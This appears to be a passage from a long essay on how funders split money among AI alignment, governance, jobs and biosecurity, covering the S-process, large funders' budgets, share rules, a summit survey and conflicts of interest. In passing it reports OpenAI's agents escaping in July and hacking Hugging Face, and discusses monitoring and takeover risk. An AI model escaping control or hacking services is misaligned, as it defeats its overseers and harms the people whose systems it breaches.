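| Rule | Alignment research | Joint project | Wage insurance design | Good on the misalignment view | Good on the jobs view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pots, no deal | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Equal pots, Nash bargain | 0 | 100 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Pots of 80 and 20, no deal | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Pots of 80 and 20, Nash bargain | 52 | 48 | 0 | 86 | 33 |
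| Expected value, equal credences, units count equally | 0 | 100 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Expected value, equal credences, misalignment units count triple | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Bargaining improves on fixed pots for both sides, but the result still depends on the pots they start with. In Bostrom's parliament, delegates with 80 and 20 per cent of the seats would expect 80 and 20 units if they couldn't agree, so they could reach the same deal as the managers of the unequal pots. A funder who uses either method still has to defend the credences. The funder also loses the ability to respond when the stakes on one side really are much higher, which is a serious loss if that side is right.

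A full parliament would be too elaborate for a funder with a staff of ten. It is more practical to divide the budget roughly into pots, ask the person in charge of each pot what they would trade, and write down the deals.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund already uses a procedure that lets people with different views spend from a shared budget. It is called the S-process, short for "simulation process". According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn, Oliver Habryka and two others developed it. It works as follows:

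1. Organisations apply. Nearly all of those considered have first received a Speculation Grant, a quick advance that guarantees them a place in the round.
2. The funders agree on four to twelve recommenders to judge the applications.
3. As in the 2024 round, recommenders draw curves for the value of each further dollar to each applicant, and the funder draws similar curves for the recommenders. The recommenders discuss theirs in meetings and revise them.
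4. The algorithm has the recommenders take turns. At each turn, a recommender's money goes to whichever applicant now offers the most value on that recommender's curves, given what others have already contributed.
5. The funder looks at the result, can adjust it and has the final say.

Suppose two judges direct $200,000 each, in steps of $100,000. Judge 1 worries about misalignment and Judge 2 about jobs. They value three applicants like this:

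| Applicant | Judge 1's value for the first, second and third $100,000 | Judge 2's value for the same |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment laboratory | 10, 8, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Labour-market survey | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 8, 4 |
| Legislative drafting team | 6, 5, 2 | 6, 5, 2 |

On the first turn, Judge 1 gives the laboratory $100,000 and Judge 2 gives the survey $100,000. They do the same on the second turn, because another $100,000 for their favourites is still worth 8, compared with 6 for the drafting team. The laboratory and the survey end up with $200,000 each, and the drafting team gets nothing. If each judge had another $100,000, both would give it to the drafting team. Judge 1 would value the team's first $100,000 at 6. Judge 2 would value its second $100,000 at 5, while the survey's next $100,000 would be worth only 4.

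Averaging the two judges' values would instead split the original $400,000 into $200,000 for the drafting team and $100,000 for each of the other two. The S-process therefore favours applicants with one enthusiastic judge over those that every judge quite likes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the fund intended this. It is a sensible way to find unusual projects, which seldom please a whole committee.

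But in this example, both judges would have preferred the average. Each values it at 10 + 6 + 5 = 21, compared with 10 + 8 = 18 for taking turns. Like the managers of fixed pots, they have missed a deal that would benefit both, though they might find it in their meetings. In 2025, the fund also added a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's curves. It recommended $676,000 for the research group FAR AI, compared with a total of $243,000 from the human recommenders.

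If two judges want the same project, one can also pretend to be indifferent, let the other fund it and save the money for something else. Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender four times, says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can't game the system much without making it obvious. That check works while the participants are few and know each other well, but it may fail if much more money and many more people are involved.

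### What the 2025 round funded

Twelve recommenders took part in the 2025 round, with Tallinn as the only funder. They were divided into a main track and two smaller ones for freedom and fairness. The Fairness Track looks for work on spreading the benefits of AI and on monopoly and discrimination. All recommenders could support any application in the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports these totals:

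| Recommenders | Planned | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track (six people) | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track (three people) | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track (three people) | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Simulated average | No separate estimate | $3.58 million |
| Total | $10–20 million | $34.33 million |

The three people on the Freedom Track directed nearly eight times as much money as the three on the Fairness Track, although the plan was to treat the tracks alike. Recommenders often crossed between tracks, and applications aimed only at fairness received $3.6 million, compared with $1.1 million for those aimed only at freedom, so the gap between the tracks does not show that freedom was the better-funded cause. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about $29 million of the total went to AI and $2.5 million to protection against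 biological threats.

Individual grants varied even more. The recommended grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, was $1.6 million. The Freedom Track supplied 97 per cent of that and the Main Track supplied $46,000, while the Fairness Track and the simulated average supplied nothing. The Main Track supplied almost all of the $1.5 million recommended for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. Both organisations would have got much less under a rule that required substantial support for each grant from a majority of the tracks.

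For 2026, the fund planned $14–28 million for the same three tracks. It also planned separate rounds of $2–4 million each for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with their own recommenders. No proposal can compete in more than one round. The separate rounds are in effect fixed pots alongside the S-process. They protect causes the usual recommenders would pass over, but they rule out trades between rounds.

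The 2026 round also put the judges under strain. Mowshowitz had over 200 applications to consider and an official time commitment of 30 hours, which allowed at most nine minutes per application even with no meetings. He spent considerably longer. He also found it hard to express many conflicting considerations as a single value for the next dollar. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, another recommender in that round criticises the process for poor division of labour, little institutional knowledge and some predictably bad choices of recommender. Mowshowitz accepts the specific criticisms but still thinks well of the process overall.

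*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announced a platform meant to fix some of these problems and open the method to many funders. Judges can stick to subjects they know. When two funders want the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would give up to $100,000, the other would give up to $150,000 and their budgets are equal, the first pays $50,000 and the second pays $100,000. *Lightcone Commons* calls this rule imperfect but good enough. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, and those grants had been decided by November.

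Nobody on the platform can block another funder's grant. This stops one group from imposing its worldview on the rest, but two funders can pay for campaigns that cancel each other out. The judges earn 2 per cent of whatever funders direct through them, which pays for careful work but also gives judges a reason to tell rich donors what they want to hear.

### What a fair procedure can justify

Unlike a director who splits the money by instinct, an organisation that uses a procedure like this can defend its budget by pointing out that people with several views had a say, under rules that everyone knew beforehand. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also publishes the amounts that each track recommended for successful applicants, so outsiders can assess in five years which track chose well. The funder could then defer more to that track's judges.

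None of this makes the split correct. If all the judges overrate alignment research by a factor of three, the algorithm will give it too much money. The tracks in the 2025 round used the same procedure and looked at the same applicants, yet one track's valuation of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was over thirty times another's. The judges can't all be right about the value of the next dollar unless they want different things, in which case no single split is right for all of them.

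The procedure is also fair only to views that someone on the panel holds, and the funder chooses the panel. Tallinn picked the tracks and decided how much to defer to each judge. A panel of union organisers using the same software would presumably produce a very different list.

A funder can test how much its choice of judges matters by rerunning the algorithm without each judge in turn. A grant that appears in every run doesn't depend on any one judge's opinion. If a grant disappears when one judge is left out, the funder should read that judge's reasons closely before paying. It may still decide to pay, since much of the purpose of the S-process is to back projects that only one good judge believes in.

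## How large funders divide their money, and what field leaders would change

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34 million of grants in its 2025 round. In 2026, the OpenAI Foundation and Coefficient Giving each expected to commit about thirty times as much. Both divide their money among programmes run by their own staff and publish enough figures to show roughly where it goes.

### Two budgets of about a billion dollars

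The OpenAI Foundation's plan dates from March 2026, when Taylor, the chair of its board, promised in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* at least $1 billion over the following year. Coefficient Giving's totals come from *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September post by the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking. The table also includes Britain's AI Security Institute, using the annual budget the institute reported in 2025, before the chancellor announced more funding.

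| Funder | Amount | Date | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion | Pledged in March 2026 for the following year | All its programmes, including disease research |
| OpenAI Foundation | $100 million | April 2026 | First life-science grants |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million to start with | May 2026 | Jobs and the economy |
| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million | June 2026, not yet final | Resilience: biological threats, cyberattacks, model safety and young people |
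| OpenAI Foundation | More than $125 million | September 2026 | Public datasets for health research |
| OpenAI Foundation | $50 million | October 2026 | 163 American community nonprofits |
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million, then $351 million, then over $1 billion | 2024, 2025 and expected for 2026 | Technical AI safety, security and training people for the field |
| Coefficient Giving | $30 million, then $65 million, then over $150 million | 2024, 2025 and 2026 up to September | Protection against biological threats |
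| AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | 2025 | Testing models, its own research and grants |

The OpenAI Foundation's five smaller sums add up to about $655 million. Of that, 38 per cent is for jobs and the economy, 34 per cent for life sciences, 20 per cent for resilience and 8 per cent for community groups. These shares are rough because they combine grants the foundation has announced, grants it was still finalising and a sum it only intends to spend. The total excludes a separate $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation, announced in October to help cities use AI in public services, because the two foundations are acting jointly.

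The foundation's spending on alignment research is harder to determine because model safety is one of four parts of the $130 million resilience programme. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, or 5 per cent of the $655 million, but there is no indication that the split is equal. None of the five sums is for international engagement. Scenario planning is part of the economic programme, where Siddarth and Zaremba want to pair imagined futures with simulated economies made up of AI agents.

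### What the OpenAI Foundation has paid out

The foundation is new to giving on this scale. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* reports that OpenAI's nonprofit listed $51 million in expenses in 2018 and $3.3 million in 2019, after the company moved its operations into a for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 lists $7.6 million in grants. Grants rose to about $41 million in 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of that was probably the single $40.5 million round for 208 community organisations described in the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

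By early December 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 (*OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列*, 2026). So it has met the pledge early, but only if commitments count as well as payments. Commitments normally exceed payments because funders usually pay out large grants over several years.

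The jobs programme has moved more slowly than its size suggests. In May, Siddarth and Zaremba expected to announce its first initiatives later in the year. In June, Zaremba said it was a separate programme because the economic transition was so large. But in August the OpenAI Foundation was still advertising for someone to lead the work, and the advertisement, *Head of Econ Lab*, listed the economy under resilience. At the start of October, the foundation's home page named three priority programmes: life sciences, resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. Funders estimating what others spend on economic transition should treat most of the $250 million as an intention until grants appear.

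OpenAI is also one of several companies funding RAISE US, a nonprofit led by Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, that plans to retrain American workers. Constantin (2026), in *RAISE US*, describes it both as a $500 million push and as a $1 billion nonprofit. Siddarth and Zaremba warn that the evidence for traditional retraining is mixed and want a broader programme. The two positions are compatible if RAISE US runs the selective, employer-linked courses that have done well in trials. Otherwise, OpenAI could be inconsistent, funding the kind of course its own foundation distrusts.

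### The reasons the foundation gives

Taylor divides the foundation's mission into using AI to solve hard problems and preparing society for the trouble AI causes. Disease research, which gets about a third of the itemised money, belongs to the first part and so isn't preparedness. The foundation has promised $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience together over a longer, unstated period, but hasn't said how much each will get.

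Zaremba uses history to argue for the preparedness half. Hydrants, fire brigades and building codes made cities safe from fire, and insulated wires, circuit breakers and independent testing made electricity safe in homes. No single measure was enough, and the protections took decades at best. AI is moving faster, so Zaremba wants to build the equivalents now. This is a decent argument for starting several kinds of work early, but a weaker guide to AI systems that might escape control, because people learned to prevent fires by living through many of them.

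Some of the foundation's reasons are proper marginal arguments. They identify work that others leave undone, which is what a funder should look for. Zaremba points out that large companies can afford to defend themselves against AI-assisted hacking, so he expects to put significant resources into institutions that can't. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) argues for funding health datasets because no single institution has enough reason to create data that everyone can use.

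Both help to choose projects within a programme, but neither explains why the economy should start with $250 million and resilience with $130 million, or what the foundation would cut to give model safety another $50 million. The closest thing to a comparison is Zaremba's remark that AI companies already invest substantially in model safety. That could justify a smaller share for alignment research, though Zaremba uses it to argue for more independent testers.

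### Coefficient Giving's sixfold rise

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, as much as in all of 2025. Its 2026 total should be about six times its 2024 total. The importance of transformative AI did not grow sixfold in those two years, so most of the rise must have another cause.

The post gives two main reasons. Its author now expects transformative AI sooner, partly because of the rise of coding agents and rapid growth in AI companies' revenue. The organisation also expects other donors to bring a lot of money and wants groups to be large enough to use it well. Both reasons favour spending early. The author thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI came late. One team plans specifically for the next few years, and the others plan for a range of possible dates.

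Part of the rise also reflects larger grants and quicker decisions. More than half of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for global catastrophic risks came in 2026. A typical grant now needs approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. This approach eases the shortage of grantmakers, but it leaves fewer people who could notice a bad grant.

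The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute. The grant is nearly twice the institute's annual budget in the table, though it probably has to last several years. The $1 billion total probably covers several years of spending too. Redwood Research's grant of more than $70 million covers two years, and the $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three. The two grants add about $138 million to Coefficient Giving's commitments for one year, but only about $58 million to what the groups can spend in that year.

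These totals leave out AI policy. Coefficient Giving welcomes Caleb Watney as the new head of its AI policy work in Washington but gives no sum for that work, so its figures don't show how it divides money between alignment research and governance. Anyone who takes the $1 billion as its whole AI budget may underestimate how much it cares about governance.

### Why a funder's split is not a recommendation

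The AI Security Institute spends nothing on retraining because ministers set it up for another purpose, and the OpenAI Foundation would depart from half of its stated mission if it stopped funding medical research. How each organisation divides its money depends partly on a decision about what it is for, so a funder that copies the division also adopts that decision.

Capacity also affects how much a programme spends. One with an experienced head and applicants it already knows will spend more than one without a leader, even if the second has better opportunities. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million of science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, to lead its life-science work. That programme had announced $225 million of grants by September, while the economic programme still had no leader in August. These grants don't show that the foundation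 had found better uses for money in medicine than in economics.

Even a perfect budget would show averages rather than marginal returns. If Coefficient Giving had already made its marginal returns equal, an outsider would see only a very large sum for alignment research and might think the field needed more. Coefficient Giving says it turns down many good proposals to keep room for its most important ones, so it has some bar for grants, but it has not said whether that bar is the same for alignment research and policy.

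These figures are better used as estimates of other funders' spending. In the worked example, others spent 150 on alignment research, and AI-specific economic work got money from a new funder only if less than about 64 of others' economic spending counted. On that scale, recent pledges for economic work look closer to 150. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, Anthropic's $200 million and at least $500 million for RAISE US total at least $950 million, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to its technical portfolio in 2026. If all of that money were real, separate and useful, a new funder using the example's weights should put nothing into economic transition.

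That assumption is doubtful. Anthropic and OpenAI both support RAISE US, so some of the money may be counted twice. The pledges cover different periods, and money for retraining does not pay for a labour-market survey. The comparison also omits AI companies' own spending on alignment. Still, economic transition looks less neglected than it did at the start of 2026. A funder who wants to support it would do better to look for particular gaps, such as the survey, than to assume that the whole activity is short of money.

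### Rules that fix a share

Some people would rather commit to a percentage in advance. In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team after less than a year. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests and that it never came close to receiving the promised share.

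The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that supplied 100 units a year, the team was due 20. If the company's total then doubled every year, those 20 units would be a fifth of it in the first year but only 2.5 per cent in the fourth. OpenAI never published how much computing the team received, so outsiders could not have enforced even this smaller promise.

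In May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty colleagues proposed in the journal Science that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. The one-third figure concerns how much to spend on safety relative to making AI more capable, so an organisation can't use it to decide how to divide an existing preparedness budget between, say, interpretability and testing.

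Nobody has derived one-third from estimates of marginal return, and no fixed share could stay right for long. With logarithmic returns, a constant share is best only if others spend nothing or keep their spending in proportion. In Gan's model of an AI company, the best schedule gave safety more than a third of computing at the start and 5 per cent at the end.

A somewhat wrong share does little harm, though, just like a moderate error in the weights. If the funder in the worked example always gave alignment research a third of its budget, it would put 33 there instead of 19 and do only 0.5 per cent less good, provided it divided the rest well. If only 25 of the economic spending counted, so that the best share for alignment was 4, the funder would still do only about 3 per cent less good by following the rule. A minimum share is therefore a useful safeguard for an organisation that expects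 to be tempted to spend less, such as a company whose safety team competes with a product launch for the same chips.

The company has to define the share in a way that others can check. If the share is a third of "AI research", managers can meet it by relabelling ordinary product testing as safety. Tying safety work to the activity that creates the danger works better. OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors, so if that ratio holds, the monitoring grows with the work. The ratio doesn't show whether 20 per cent is enough, but an auditor could at least check that the monitors were running.

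American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their investment assets each year. The rule doesn't bind the OpenAI Foundation, which is not a private foundation. Its stake in OpenAI was worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, and 5 per cent of that would be more than $8 billion a year, compared with a pledge of 0.6 per cent. Critics call the pledge far too small. Cook's later calculations lend them some support, since the best constant rate for AI safety money was 4–6 per cent a year. But AI preparedness could hardly use $8 billion next year when Coefficient Giving is too short of staff to place $1 billion, so the foundation would have to put most of the money into medicine or direct help for workers. A sensible compromise would be to publish a schedule of rising payouts, so that grantees could plan and critics could check whether the foundation kept to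 it.

### What field leaders wanted in February 2026

People who work on these risks may disagree with the funders. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting about threats to humanity's survival, surveyed the people due to attend, and 59 agreed to have their answers shared. Their median estimate for the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control over humanity's future before 2100 was 25 per cent. Their median estimate for the year by which AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving was 2033, with AGI defined as AI able to do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

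The survey asked whether, "on the current margin", the community working on existential risks should direct more or less money and effort to each of several risks. Answers ran from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more".

| Risk or field | Average score |
|---|---|
| People using AI to seize power | +0.78 |
| Making the future better, beyond merely surviving | +0.51 |
| Misaligned AI taking over | −0.14 |

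Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more devoted to the risk of AI being used to seize power. The negative score for misalignment attracted more attention, because many respondents had built their careers around that danger, but −0.14 is too small to support a firm conclusion. If individual answers typically differed from the average by about one point, the standard error would be 0.13, almost as large as the score.

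The average also hides a disagreement between respondents who expected AGI by 2032, who leaned towards more work on misalignment, and those who expected it later, who leaned substantially towards less. The organisers did not ask for reasons, so any explanation is a guess. People who think the dangerous systems are six years away may feel that nothing else will matter if alignment fails, while those who think they are fifteen years away may expect companies and later funders to do much of the work on misalignment.

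Respondents also chose up to three of 14 kinds of work that they thought most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy (pressing AI companies to behave better), and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 per cent, or about nine people.

One critic thought the organisers had invited people who largely shared an outlook, which the critic estimated made up perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Before the meeting, attendees had also received essays by prominent colleagues, several of which argued for more work on the seizure of power. The critic called the result an echo chamber, in which central figures circulate an argument, poll the people who have read it and report that the field agrees. An organiser replied that many attendees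 had thought about these questions well beforehand, and that many had probably answered before reading the essays. Both could be right, because respondents can sincerely hold views that they all picked up from the same few people.

The sample leaves out other groups too. Another critic named five that think differently from the summit's core, among them the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning researchers and people at Anthropic. One attendee thought that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. People who expect AGI to be far off seldom become leaders in AI safety. AI researchers in the 2023 survey that RAND cites put the full automation of labour at 2116, more than eighty years after the date given at the summit for something similar. Since people who gave later dates tended to be less enthusiastic about work on misalignment,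 a broader sample might have given that work an even lower score.

The phrase "on the current margin" is also ambiguous. Some respondents may have imagined a growing total and voted for more of everything, with extra for whatever seemed neglected. Others may have imagined a fixed total, where more for one risk means less for another. A person who thinks misalignment is the greatest danger could answer "more" if the total is growing but "less" if it is fixed, because misalignment already gets the most money. One respondent explained that all the issues deserved much more support and that the answers reflected how neglected each issue was. Another said that the choice among kinds of work depended heavily on who was giving the money and how. The survey would have been far more useful if it had shown people the current split and asked them to divide $100 million.

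Seven months after the survey ranked technical research tenth, Coefficient Giving was on track to nearly triple its spending on technical safety, security and field-building. This doesn't necessarily contradict the survey, because Coefficient Giving may have expanded its policy work as well, and OpenAI's agents escaped in July, between the survey and the post. But if the respondents were right in February that policy needed money more urgently, the case for funding policy is stronger now, unless policy funding has grown just as fast.

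Even a funder who trusts the survey completely would gain little by acting on it. Suppose it led the funder in the worked example to raise the weights on governance and international engagement by a fifth. Alignment research would drop from 19 to 5, and nearly all of the difference would go to those two activities. Measured by the new weights, the new split would do about 1 per cent more good than the old one. The answers matter much more if respondents think governance is worth two or three times what funders assume, but they couldn't say that on a scale from −2 to +2.

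### Funders with a stake in AI companies

The work that summit attendees most wanted to expand includes putting pressure on AI companies, but many large funders in the field have a financial interest in one of those companies. The OpenAI Foundation has the most obvious conflict. It controls OpenAI (Fortune, 2026), and almost all its wealth consists of OpenAI shares and rights to more of them. The equity alone was worth $140 billion at the end of 2025. If a new law cut that value by a tenth, the foundation would lose $14 billion, equal to fourteen years of grants at the rate it pledged in March. That could make even a well-meaning director less willing to fund the people who drafted the law.

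The attorneys general of California and Delaware acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence when they approved OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 and attached conditions, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. When the deal closed, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Of the five people whose appointments Taylor announced in March, three had worked at OpenAI, including Zaremba, a co-founder. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, told the Chronicle that the first grants were "an embarrassingly small amount of money" given OpenAI's resources. The $1 billion pledge weakens that complaint but does not resolve the concerns about independence.

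The foundation and its defenders can reply that it controls the company, so its safety committee can halt the release of a model. No other funder has that power, and a grantmaker with no stake in OpenAI couldn't get it by spending its whole budget. They can also point out that in September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, to its board. Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI, which gives him useful knowledge but makes his appointment less likely to satisfy people who want outsiders.

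The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says that the 163 community nonprofits that received grants may use any company's AI tools, or none. The grants are unrestricted, so the foundation has little means of steering the nonprofits towards ChatGPT. It is therefore not buying customers outright, but the grants could still bring OpenAI customers. The fund exists to explore how AI can help communities, and an organisation that sets out to use AI is more likely to become a customer than one given the same money to investigate AI's harms. The foundation's model safety grants raise a similar question about whether its funding favours OpenAI. Taylor promises support for independent testing, and that promise will be easier to believe once the foundation has paid for a test whose results reflect badly on OpenAI.

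Other funders have conflicts of interest too. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports much of Coefficient Giving's work, and Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. Coefficient Giving's co-founder Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. Many of the donors who made pledges after Anthropic's share sale still work there. These ties are looser than the OpenAI Foundation's, since neither funder controls Anthropic, and both men were funding AI safety long before the company existed. But a field that relies on all these donors could have plenty of money for research that AI companies welcome and little for work they would resist.

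Some independent researchers do work on awkward subjects. Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Coefficient Giving's new grant will let Redwood grow. An equally searching investigation of Anthropic, paid for by a funder with Anthropic ties, would be even more reassuring. Funders can lower the risk of bias by letting outside panels that they can't overrule decide on such grants, or by promising several years of money so that grantees don't lose next year's budget over an unwelcome finding.

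A donor with no stake in an AI company can support outside investigations and campaigns for binding rules more easily than a funder with AI shares can. The OpenAI Foundation can readily pay for health data, community groups and most kinds of model testing, so another donor's money adds less in those areas. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, so it depends on other donors, and a small foundation with no such ties may do more good there than its size would suggest.
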